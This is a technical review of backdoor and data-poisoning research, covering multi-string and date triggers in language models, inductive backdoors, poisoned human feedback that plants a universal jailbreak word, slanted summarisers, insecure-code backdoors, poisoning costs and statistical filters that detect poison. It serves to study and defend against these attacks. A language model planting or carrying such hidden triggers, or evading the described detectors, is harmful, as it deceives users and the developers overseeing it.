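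Kaneko tested this on open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the backdoor fired only if *k* particular strings all appeared in the input, with *k* from 1 to 10. Some of the examples without the trigger contained up to *k* − 1 of the strings, and these served the same purpose as Lin and colleagues' mixed samples. Kaneko trained the attacker's model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, and the defender's to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko gave each side 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 labelled examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the error down to 5%.

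The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as *k* grew. At every *k*, the attacker's median requirement was equal to the defender's or one step lower. One step is a factor of about three, so the match is approximate.

In that comparison, the defender was given correct labels. In a harder version, the defender had only the poisoned model, used an existing method to search for strings that activated the backdoor, and labelled inputs according to the model's responses. This made no difference when the trigger had one or two strings, and with three to eight the defender needed about one step more. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed to recover the trigger even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most failed, although the backdoors were in place. A long combination can therefore protect an attacker in practice, because it makes triggered examples hard to find.

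Another experiment tested a rule that really is hard to learn. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers x₁, …, x₁₆ between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoor was to fire if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

where the weights w were the attacker's secret. When a single weight was 1 and the rest were 0, the rule depended on one secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy at telling triggers from other inputs, and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. When all 16 weights were random, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

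Kaneko also measured how precisely models learn existing kinds of text trigger. With 10,000 triggered examples each, backdoors that respond to a sentence structure succeeded 84% of the time, and those that respond to a writing style succeeded 76% of the time. They also activated on 12% and 18% of inputs without the trigger, respectively, so a developer could discover them by accident in ordinary testing.

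The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and representative examples of the trigger. It also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor, which excludes attacks such as Sleeper Agent, whose training images never contain the trigger. Still, an attacker who can only mislabel data can't rely on secrecy to make a trigger impossible to reconstruct.

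### Dates and triggers missing from the data

A backdoor in a language model can be triggered by circumstances, such as the date, as well as by particular words. Pallakonda and colleagues used the year 2026 as a trigger. If a developer's software automatically inserts the current date into the model's input, such a backdoor activates when that year arrives, with no further action by the attacker.

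The rule a model learns from such data is less clear. Pallakonda and colleagues contrasted 2026 with earlier years, and their examples fit both "the text contains 2026" and "the year is 2026 or later". Only the first rule depends on a fixed string. Testing the model on a prompt dated 2027 would show which rule it had learned.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the fine-tuning data. In the Terminator films, the title character is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the second. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the protector's benevolent goals. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's murderous goals instead. The link between the year and the behaviour came from what the model had learned about the films in pretraining.

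A developer who searched the fine-tuning data for the trigger or for harmful answers would find neither. Kaneko's argument doesn't cover this case, because the training examples look nothing like the prompts that activate the backdoor. A defender could repeat the training and get the same backdoor without learning which year activates it. But the attacker has less freedom, because the method works only with associations the model already has.

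## Backdoors that perform a second task

Functionality covers both complex triggers and what the model does once the trigger is present. Most of the backdoors so far make the model give every triggered input the same label.

### The label function

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoor by two functions. The function μ adds the trigger to an input. The label function ν(x, y) takes an input x and its correct label y and returns the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. For a classifier with K labels, the table orders backdoors by what ν depends on.

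| Backdoor | Label function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed label | ν(x, y) = c | Every triggered sign becomes a speed limit |
| Labels shifted by class | ν(x, y) = (y + 1) mod K | A triggered 3 becomes a 4, a triggered 4 becomes a 5 |
| Any label the attacker chooses | ν(x, y) = c, with a different trigger for each c | The attacker decides at test time whether a cat becomes a dog or a truck |
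| A different task | ν(x, y) depends on x itself | A model that counts faces identifies people |

The model only has to recognise the trigger when the attacker's label is fixed, but when labels are shifted it must also classify the input correctly, because the attacker's label depends on the correct one. Researchers often call this second attack "all-to-all", but Doan, Lao and Li (2022) point out in *Marksman Backdoor* that the attacker still has only one possible wrong label for each input. To choose any label freely, the attacker needs a trigger for every label, and the model has to tell the triggers apart. The last kind of backdoor uses information that the correct label doesn't contain, so training on the main task may teach the model little of what the backdoor needs.

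All of these backdoors have to share the main task's outputs. When developers openly train a model for several tasks, they usually give it a separate output layer for each. An attacker has to use the existing output layer, so every answer to the backdoor task must be one of the main task's labels. A model with five labels can give only five different answers to the backdoor task, and the attacker must decide in advance what each label stands for, such as "3" for a particular person.

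### A reader of numbers that adds and multiplies

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested two elaborate label functions. In both experiments, as in the one with film reviews that mentioned Ed Wood, they altered the training code and left the stored data clean, so neither is a data poisoning attack. The code computed a loss for each backdoor task and added it to the ordinary loss.

The main task in the first experiment was to read a two-digit number, as a machine that processes cheques might. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put pairs of MNIST digits side by side to make 60,000 images, and trained a small convolutional network with 100 outputs. One pattern of pixels in the lower left corner made the model add the two digits, and another made it multiply them. Given an image of 73, the model output 73 without a trigger, 10 with the addition trigger and 21 with the multiplication trigger.

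The largest possible sum is 18 and the largest product is 81, so every answer was already among the model's labels. The code could also calculate the false labels from the correct one:

- addition: ν(x, y) = (y div 10) + (y mod 10)
- multiplication: ν(x, y) = (y div 10) · (y mod 10)

Here "div" gives the first digit and "mod" the second.

The model now had three losses to reduce, and they conflicted, because an image of 73 with a trigger has a different right answer for each task. If one loss has too much weight, the model learns that task at the expense of the others. An attacker who only supplies code can't watch the training and adjust the weights, so the code set them automatically with an existing method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It looks for weights α that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

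‖α₀∇ℓ₀ + α₁∇ℓ₁ + α₂∇ℓ₂‖²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of each task's loss. Suppose there are only two tasks, with gradients at right angles to each other and of lengths 1 and 3. MGDA gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A small training step in the combined direction then reduces both losses by the same amount, whereas with equal weights it would reduce the second loss nine times as much as the first.

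| Training | Reading | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Backdoors, equal weights | 94.5% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Backdoors, MGDA | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The clean model scores nearly 10% on addition without having learned to add, because the sum of the digits equals the number itself for the ten numbers from 00 to 09. The product of the digits equals the number only for 00, so the model scores 1% on multiplication.

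MGDA helped only slightly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say it beat equal weights on the main task by 3% or more, but their results show a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The label functions probably contributed more to the high accuracy on all three tasks. Both functions depend only on y, so a network that can read the two digits has little left to learn, and the backdoor is a more complicated version of shifting each label by one.

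### A counter of faces that identifies people

In the second experiment, the label function depended on the picture itself. The main task was to count the faces in a photograph, which a developer might do to measure how many people use a room. When a particular pixel was dark, the model instead reported which of four people was in the picture. Someone who could see only the published counts could then learn who had been in the room.

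Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 22,424 training photographs from a collection showing 2,356 people. They gave a pretrained ResNet-18 five outputs, for one, two, three, four, and five or more faces. For the backdoor, they randomly selected four people with more than 90 photographs each and reused the same five outputs. Four stood for these people, and the fifth meant that none of them was present.

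To produce the right backdoor label, the attack code needed the identity of the person in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read this from the image's metadata or run its own face classifier. In the calculator experiment, the code had needed only the correct label.

Both tasks had very uneven classes. About 63% of the photographs showed one face and under 4% showed four, so the researchers sampled the rarer counts more often. The imbalance was worse for the backdoor task, because more than 22,000 photographs contained none of the four people. A model that always answered "none of them" would have been right about 98% of the time but useless to the attacker. The attack code therefore divided the loss on each photograph by the number of photographs in the batch with the same backdoor label. If 62 photographs in a batch show strangers and two show the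 first target, each photograph of a stranger has a weight of 1/62 and each photograph of the target has a weight of 1/2, so the two groups have equal influence.

The backdoored model identified the four people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for the clean model, which kept counting faces. Accuracy on the counting task fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider 62% high because they did not choose the network or the sampling for identifying people. It is far below the calculator's 95% and too low for reliable surveillance from a single picture. An attacker who sees many pictures of the same room, however, could combine the answers.

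Backdoors that perform a second task also have the greatest advantage over attacks on unpoisoned models. Researchers have made an unpoisoned classifier perform a different task only by using a perturbation that covered almost 90% of the image, whereas the face-counting backdoor needed one pixel.

### What poisoned data alone could do

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the face-counting model as an example of functionality, but neither paper shows that an attacker could achieve it by poisoning data alone.

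In the calculator experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with replacing a fixed share of each training batch with triggered images, which is close to data poisoning. MGDA did better than any fixed share. This shows that control of the loss is useful, but not that poisoned data would fail. Even the equal-weight result of 93–94% gives little idea of how much poison would be needed, because the code computed both backdoor losses alongside the ordinary one. If it used whole batches for each, two-thirds of the images the model learned from had a trigger.

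The evidence is better for label functions that depend only on the class. Gu and colleagues used mislabelled images to create a backdoor that turns each digit i into i + 1, though they also had some control over the training settings. *Mithridates* also reports success in a simplified data-only test with two backdoor labels that depended on the true class, but the attack needed more poison than the primitive sub-task.

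A backdoor that identifies people would be harder to plant this way. The attacker would need many photographs of each target with the dark pixel, and also triggered photographs of other people, so that the model learned when to answer "none of them". Ninety pictures of each of the four targets would alone add 360 images, or about 1.6% of the training set. Anyone who counted the faces would see that many of the labels were wrong. However, the developer's sampling could help the attacker, because photographs labelled with a rare count would come up in training many times as often as those labelled "one". Neither paper establishes how much poison would be enough.

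### Choosing the wrong label at test time

An attacker who poisons a web dataset may not know which class will matter once someone deploys the model. With a backdoor that can produce any label, the attacker doesn't have to choose a class in advance. The obvious way to build one is to plant a separate patch for each class, but the amount of poisoned data might grow with the number of classes.

Doan and colleagues replaced the patches with a neural network that takes an image and a target label c and produces a faint pattern for that combination:

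T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

The pattern g changes each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The attacker trains this network together with the victim's classifier, and so must control the training. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on four datasets with 10 to 200 classes. Separate patches succeeded 49% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

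They then tested whether the finished trigger network would work when the attacker doesn't control training. They used it to poison data and trained new classifiers on that data from scratch, some with a different architecture. The attack success rate was still above 99% on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, which suggests that poisoned data is enough once the triggers exist.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, got much weaker results when they tried the same thing. With 10% of the data poisoned, Marksman triggers worked 38% of the time on CIFAR-10, 33% on traffic signs and 4% on Tiny-ImageNet. Their explanation is that a "10% poisoning rate" can mean two things. An attacker who controls training can poison a new random tenth of the images in every pass. After 100 passes, an image's chance of never having carried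 a trigger is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so the model has trained on nearly every image both with and without a trigger. An attacker who only supplies data poisons a fixed tenth, and the rest stays clean throughout. If Doan and colleagues also poisoned a new tenth in every pass for their new classifiers, this would account for the disagreement.

Huang and colleagues' own attack uses "positive triggers". The attacker trains a classifier on clean data, then computes a small change to each image that pushes this classifier towards the chosen label. Adding the changed images to the training set under that label strengthens a connection that the model would partly learn anyway. The attack resembles Narcissus, but its pattern differs for each image and target label. The table gives attack success averaged over all target labels when the poisoned images have false labels.

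| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images per class at 1% | Patches, 1% | Positive triggers, 1% | Patches, 10% | Positive triggers, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 9 | 23.6% | 85.5% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 5 | 0.2% | 22.2% | 5.0% | 63.5% |

(The running text of the paper gives 84.4% for patches on CIFAR-10 at 1%.)

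At a fixed poisoning rate, success falls as the number of classes grows, partly because each class gets fewer poisoned images. This can't be the only reason, because Tiny-ImageNet at 10% has 50 poisoned images per class, the same as CIFAR-10 at 1%, yet patches worked 5% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet and 95% on CIFAR-10, and positive triggers worked 64% and 99% of the time. The datasets also differ in image size and difficulty, so the number of classes doesn't explain the whole gap. Ten percent is also a high poisoning rate, and on Tiny-ImageNet the patches reduced clean accuracy from 59% to 53%.

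The attack required poisoning even more images when their labels were left correct. With 10% of the images poisoned this way, positive triggers worked 92% of the time on CIFAR-10, 40% on traffic signs and 24% on Tiny-ImageNet. Patches failed almost completely on the last two.

Some of the success of positive triggers does not depend on the backdoor, so an attacker who can compute them has a fairly good attack without poisoning any data. Huang and colleagues computed triggers with four different networks and applied them to a clean classifier, where the triggers worked between 41% and 76% of the time. Poisoning 1% of the data raised this to between 82% and 97%.

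### A thousand classes with two images each

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) made the triggers for different classes share parts, so that an image poisoned for one class also helps the attack on others. Their attacker changes only the data, but has access to the labelled dataset and an existing image model.

The attacker runs 25 images from each class through that model and reduces its internal features to the 30 that best separate the classes. Each class then gets a 30-digit binary code. A digit is 1 if the class average for that feature is above the average of all classes, and 0 otherwise. The trigger displays the code as a grid of black and white squares that covers 3.8% of the image. Similar classes have similar codes, so a wolf's grid would differ from a dog's in only a few squares.

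Suppose the attacker poisons 2,000 images, two for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two examples per class are very few for learning a new pattern. But if about half of the classes have a 1 in a given position, the model can learn what the corresponding square means from roughly 1,000 poisoned images where it is black and another 1,000 where it is white.

Schneider and colleagues compared this with unrelated random grids for each class:

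| Poisoned images | Per class | Shared code, visible grid | Random grids | Shared code, blended over the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% |

The random grids do better at the end of training because 30 digits are too few to give every class a different code, so some similar classes share one. But the model learns the grids all at once or not at all, and only after about 70 passes through the data, when it is starting to overfit. If the developer stops training earlier, the model may never learn the backdoor.

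Schneider and colleagues argue that attacking every class separately would require poisoning more than 10% of ImageNet, since older attacks used hundreds of images for a single class. But their own random grids needed only eight images per class, so a shared code reduces the number of poisoned images by a factor closer to four than fifty. Even so, 2,000 images is few for 1,000 targets. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 51 images to bring a single-target backdoor on ImageNet to half of its maximum success, so a thousand times as many targets took only about 40 times as many poisoned images. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different triggers and standards of success.

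The sharing also makes it harder to defend a single class. Schneider and colleagues poisoned one image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount increased, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. A developer who carefully checks the images of one sensitive class could still train a model with a backdoor that targets it, because most of the poison is in other classes.

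To see how the attack scales, they kept the poison at 12,000 images and increased the number of classes:

| Classes | Training images | Poisoned images per class | Shared code | Random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 6 | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 3 | 91.8% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 2 | 47.3% | 0.02% |

The number of poisoned images needed still grows with the number of classes, but sharing slows the growth. Two images per class gave 80% success with 1,000 classes and 47% with 6,000. Some of that drop may be due to the 6,000-class models' different architecture and training schedule. A longer code might also have helped, since the same 30 digits had to distinguish six times as many classes. The abstract's description of the attack as controlling 6,000 classes with 0.15% of the data is generous, because the backdoor failed more than half the time.

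These grids are plainly visible. In *IU*, a neural network turns the same class codes into faint patterns, and two poisoned images per class achieved 72% success on ImageNet. This is slightly less effective than the visible grid, which achieved 80%. The improvement reported in *IU* looks enormous because the baseline is the blended version of Schneider and colleagues' attack, which achieved 0.4%. The invisible trigger also transfers poorly to some victim models. On a vision transformer, two images per class gave 5% success and eight gave 75%. The patterns are trained to fool an existing ImageNet classifier, so part of their success may come from the same effect as with positive triggers.

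### Slanted text about a chosen name

The limit on outputs matters much less in a language model, which can write almost anything. A backdoor can make the model produce gibberish, switch to German or issue an extra tool call, none of which a classifier can do with a fixed set of labels. In some cases the two tasks also don't conflict. An article has many acceptable summaries, and one of them may serve the attacker's purpose, whereas a photograph of a cat has only one correct label.

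In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) backdoored a summarisation model so that it behaved normally unless an article mentioned a chosen name. When the name appeared, the summary was still about the article but had a more positive, negative or insulting tone. The name is a semantic trigger that can occur naturally in text, so articles the attacker didn't write can activate the backdoor.

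Many different outputs would serve the attacker here, so a label function in the earlier sense can't describe the goal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead define a meta-task, a test that returns 1 if an output has the desired slant and 0 if it doesn't. In their experiments the test was another model, such as a sentiment classifier. They attached it to the summariser during training and adjusted the summariser to lower its ordinary loss while also passing the classifier's test. This attack also required control of the training.

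The table covers a summariser with 140 million parameters, trained on BBC news. It gives the share of summaries that the classifier judged to have each slant when the article contained the trigger.

| Slant | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41% | 65% |
| Negative | 59% | 74% |
| Toxic | 31% | 49% |
| Insulting | 8% | 21% |
| Implies "success" | 15% | 43% |
| Implies "disaster" | 9% | 48% |

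Summary quality hardly changed on the usual measure, ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a summary written by a person. For the positive slant, the score fell from 41.7 to 40.2. But ROUGE doesn't measure truth or tone. For an article about a lion that had escaped from a park in South Africa, the backdoored model's summary called the animal "a badass lion" and scored slightly higher than the original model's summary.

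The measure of slant also has a weakness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the same classifiers to train the backdoor and to score it, so a model could score well by learning which text the classifier rates highly. A text generator that they gave a positive slant shows signs of this. The classifier rated 94% of its triggered texts as positive, up from 48%, but a sample passage about the lion used the word "fantastic" three times in four sentences, which a reader would probably notice.

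Text without the trigger also changed, because the training penalised the slant wherever the name was absent. The text generator's ordinary output fell from 48% positive to 35%. On a set of patents, positive summaries of untriggered documents fell from 84% to 44%, a larger change than the trigger produced. A developer could have noticed the problem by comparing the model's general tone with that of a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also propose testing a list of suspect names by inserting each one and checking whether the output shifts.

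In 2021, planting such a slant through data alone was difficult because the attacker needed many summaries that were both accurate and slanted. Writing them by hand was slow, and writing them automatically required the model that the attack was meant to create. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first trained a slanted model, had it write summaries, discarded the poor ones and added the rest to a public dataset. They found that the slant could pass to models further down the supply chain. The difficulty has since largely disappeared, because ordinary chat models will write a favourable summary on request. A similar attack poisons instruction data to promote a product, and it needs no access to the training code.

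### Poisoned human feedback

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest annotator can influence the language model without writing any of the training text.

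Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, corrupted the human feedback used in training to plant a trigger word that unlocks harmful answers. They compare the word to the command that gives a computer's user full administrative rights, because adding it to any prompt makes the model comply. Ordinary jailbreaks, by contrast, require a search for wording that gets past the model's training.

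The behaviour is more general than most backdoors in language models, because the model has to give a different harmful answer to each request, including requests unlike those in the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr found it significantly harder to plant with common techniques than earlier backdoors. A likely reason is that the poisoned data affects the language model only through the reward model. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, about 30 examples were enough to make the model give harmful answers, but those examples showed it exactly what to write. A poisoned preference only marks which of two answers the reward model should favour. The reward model must first learn the trigger from such comparisons, and the language model must then learn, during its own training, that harmful answers get a high score when the trigger word is present.

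### Second tasks for agents and coding models

An agent acts as well as writes, so an attacker can target its actions too. The hidden command in *SilentCall* left the requested work intact. As with a slanted summary, a user who checks only whether the work was done will find nothing wrong.

Insecure code is a more varied output than the agent's fixed command, because the flaw has to fit whatever program the user asked for, yet Paxton-Fear needed far fewer examples. The number of possible outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much poisoned data a second task needs. The model's existing abilities seem to matter more, and the same may be true of classifiers. The face-counting network had to learn four people's faces as well as the trigger, and it was the least accurate of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored classifiers.

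## Measured costs of combining the objectives

The amounts of poisoned data that published attacks need are hard to compare because each paper uses its own network, dataset and measure of success. For a more controlled comparison, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted five backdoors in the same kind of network, ResNet-18, trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. For each, they measured the resistance point, the poisoning rate at which backdoor accuracy reaches about half its maximum.

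### Five backdoors in one network

| Backdoor | Objective added to strength | Resistance point | Poisoned images | Multiple of the primitive sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive sub-task | None | 0.006% | 3 | 1 |
| Clean-label | Stealthiness (label) | 0.018% | 9 | 3 |
| Mixed labels | Functionality (output) | 0.053% | 27 | 9 |
| Single pixel | Stealthiness (trigger) | 0.194% | 97 | 32 |
| Composite | Functionality (trigger) | 0.256% | 128 | 43 |

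Each added objective increased the amount of poison, but by very different factors. Stealthiness was not consistently cheaper than functionality, or the reverse.

The figures also depend on how Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built the attacks. They simplified or strengthened each one so that it would need as little poison as possible. Their composite trigger is a pattern of pixels that changes size and moves around the image, to imitate a physical object seen from different places. Lin and colleagues used the term "composite backdoor" for something different, a combination of two ordinary objects. The single-pixel trigger sits in the top right corner. It is stealthy only in that it changes little of the image, since the poisoned images have false labels.

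For mixed labels, the attacker wants the model to label triggered images from the first five classes 0 and those from the other classes 1. A model that recognised the trigger but ignored the class could label every triggered image 0 and be right on half of them. That is about the accuracy at which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure the resistance point, so 27 images may be enough to teach the model to recognise the trigger but not how the label depends on the class.

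The clean-label figure of nine images warrants the most caution. The attack, Narcissus, computes a pattern that resembles the target class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let this pattern change each colour value by up to 32 out of 255, whereas Zeng and colleagues had allowed 16 in the training images. The looser limit makes the attack stronger and the images easier to spot, so the figure applies to an attack with correct labels but without a well-hidden trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov defend the looser limit on the grounds that developers in their scenario do not inspect the data. They also note that some clean-label attacks blend a triggered image of another class into an image of the target class. If the allowed change is large enough, the result is the triggered image itself, which has a false label.

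Narcissus also has the advantage of computing its trigger on a substitute model, which the other four attacks do not do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude such triggers from their analysis. With an arbitrary patch, keeping the labels correct requires far more than nine poisoned images.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested only 27 rates. If they spaced these rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring rates differ by about 30%, which is roughly the gap between the single pixel and the composite trigger. The other gaps are much wider.

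### The same backdoors under more resistant settings

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then retrained the models with hyperparameters that they had chosen for resistance to the primitive sub-task.

| Backdoor | Poisoned images, original settings | Poisoned images, resistant settings | Increase | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive sub-task | 3 | 16 | 5.3 times | 2.8 points |
| Clean-label | 9 | 33 | 3.7 times | 3.5 points |
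| Mixed labels | 27 | 72 | 2.7 times | 3.3 points |
| Single pixel | 97 | 294 | 3.0 times | 2.5 points |
| Composite | 128 | 388 | 3.0 times | 3.1 points |

The order stayed the same, but the composite trigger now needed 24 times as many images as the primitive sub-task, down from 43 times. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain the smaller relative gains for the four realistic attacks by their higher starting points. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed-label backdoor started well below the single pixel and gained less. The search had also optimised the settings against the primitive sub-task, so they unsurprisingly work best against it.

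The gap changes again with settings that sacrifice more accuracy. At 74.5% clean accuracy, the single-pixel backdoor needed 890 images and the primitive sub-task needed 28, a ratio of about 32. At 46.9%, they needed 4,705 and 312, a ratio of 15. The relative number of images a small trigger needs therefore varies with the settings, even on one dataset. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) likewise found a range of hyperparameters that make models both accurate and robust to backdoor poisoning.

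### Rates reported in other papers

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also list the poisoning rates in 15 earlier papers, which range from 0.05% for Narcissus to 50% for the language model that slants its summaries. The median is 1.5% for the nine attacks they class as stealthy and about 9% for the six they class as functional. The list isn't enough to show that functionality requires six times as much poisoning as stealthiness.

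Authors usually report a rate at which their attack works, not the lowest such rate. For several attacks on the list, far less poison has been enough, and others do not rely on poisoned data alone:

| Attack | Rate in the list | Why the rate says little about the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 88% success at 0.05% on CIFAR-10, in Zeng and colleagues' tests |
| Noise that differs from image to image | 10% | More than 95% success at 2% |
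| Rotation | 1% | 90% success at 0.05% when only stop signs set it off |
| Any label chosen at test time (Marksman) | 5% | The attacker controls training |
| Physical trigger | 33% | The cited attack changes the training code |
| Slanted summaries | 50% | The attacker controls training |

The datasets also range from small photographs to news articles, and the classification is loose. For example, BadNets counts as stealthy, although its patch is visible and its labels are false. The rates in the list differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of 43 in the controlled test. Much of the spread in the list probably reflects how researchers set up their experiments.

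### Whether an added objective must cost more poison

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that any further objective constrains the attack and weakens the signal from which the model learns the backdoor. For example, a smaller trigger leaves more of the image's ordinary features visible, and a trigger that changes position gives the model no fixed pattern to memorise.

One version of this argument is certainly true. Let n(a) be the number of poisoned examples that an attack a needs, A the set of all possible attacks, and S the subset that are stealthy. Then

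min n(a) over S ≥ min n(a) over A

because the best stealthy attack also belongs to A. However, the two sides can be equal, in which case stealthiness is free. The inequality also compares only the best possible attacks. The primitive sub-task puts a random pattern on randomly chosen images, and nobody has shown that it is the best attack in A. A stealthy attack could therefore need less poison than the primitive sub-task without contradicting the inequality.

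Optimised triggers come close to doing so, as Feng and colleagues' five-image attack showed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a different optimised attack, by Hayase and Oh, an order of magnitude weaker than their sub-task because it requires 0.08% of the data instead of 0.006%. But the 0.08% is of a two-class version of CIFAR-10. If that version has the usual 5,000 images per class, the attack needs eight images, compared with three for the sub-task. Hayase and Oh's attack also requires the attacker to have at least a quarter of the training data, and it works only on certain architectures.

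For a given kind of trigger, the argument holds up much better. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, kept the poisoning rate at 0.3% on MNIST and varied the size of the trigger, measured by its l2 norm:

| l2 norm of the trigger | Success, balanced classes | Success, one class 200 times as large as each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14% | 36% |
| 2 | 34% | 49% |
| 4 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 52% | 100% |
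| 8 | 91% | 100% |

Keeping success above 90% on CIFAR-10 with triggers below 0.8 required poisoning 10% of the data. The second column shows that the trade-off for using a smaller trigger also depends on the dataset. In the unbalanced data, the attacker's target was the largest class, which the model already tended to predict.

Carefully selecting which images to poison has helped both attacks with false labels and those with correct ones (clean-label attacks), so it could also change the trade-offs measured in the controlled comparison. If it helps clean-label attacks more than others, figures based on random selection overstate how much a skilled attacker loses by keeping labels correct.

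None of the five backdoors is both stealthy and functional, so the comparison doesn't show whether the losses from the two objectives multiply. Huang and colleagues' backdoor for any target label provides partial evidence. With 10% of the images poisoned, switching from false to correct labels lowered its success rate by 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 55 on traffic signs and about 40 on Tiny-ImageNet. Stealthiness reduced success more on the datasets with more classes, where the backdoor was already harder to plant. The loss on CIFAR-10 may look small partly because success with false labels was close to 100%, and the attacker may have poisoned more images than necessary.

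### How statistical filters find poisoned examples

An attacker also risks having the poisoned examples filtered out before the final model is trained. Many filters first train a model on the suspect data and look for examples that it handles unusually.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which a small group of examples stands apart:

1. Train a model on all the data.
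2. For each label, collect the features that a late layer computes for every example, and subtract their average.
3. Find v, the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that the representations of poisoned examples line up more with one another than with those of clean examples because they share the trigger. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, adding poisoned pictures of cars labelled "cat" to the real cats raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method failed on the raw pixels, where ordinary variation obscured the trigger.

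Tran and colleagues also proved when such a filter must work. Let ε here be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and let σ bound the spread of both the clean and the poisoned group in every direction. The filter can separate the groups if the distance between their centres is at least

σ · √(6/ε)

The distance sufficient for the filter to succeed is about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 77σ when 0.1% are. Poisoning fewer examples therefore helps the attacker in two ways, because there are fewer to plant and the filter has less signal to detect. The filter may still succeed at shorter distances.

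The required distance grows at the same rate as the trigger size on Seddik and Seddik's linear budget curve. In the earlier example with a 0.1% poisoned share, an attack on the linear model needed a trigger of 79 standard deviations for 90% success, just above the 77 at which separation is guaranteed if the data spread equally in all directions. An attack on the feature-learning model needed only 10.6. By this measure, enlarging the trigger to make up for scarce poison in a linear model also makes the poison easier to detect, while an attack on a feature-learning model avoids much of this added risk of detection. However, the comparison applies to raw inputs, and real filters use learned features, which can amplify the trigger.

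*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) relies on a backdoored network giving clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. The network labels a clean cat "cat" because it finds features of cats, and a poisoned car "cat" because it finds features of cars together with the trigger. The method therefore takes the activations of the last hidden layer for each label, reduces them to fewer dimensions and sorts them into two clusters with k-means. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means finds two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned, so the defender must still decide whether a split is suspicious. Subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, also leave the two groups poorly separated.

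A third signal is learning speed. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. The average loss always fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. The trigger is a simple clue to the label, whereas many clean images are hard to classify. Models generally learned the more successful attacks faster.

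This seems to contradict Turner and colleagues, who found mislabelled poison among the examples with the highest loss, but they measured the loss with a model trained on clean data. Such a model gives a false label a high loss, whereas a model trained on the poisoned data has learned to predict the false label whenever the trigger is present.

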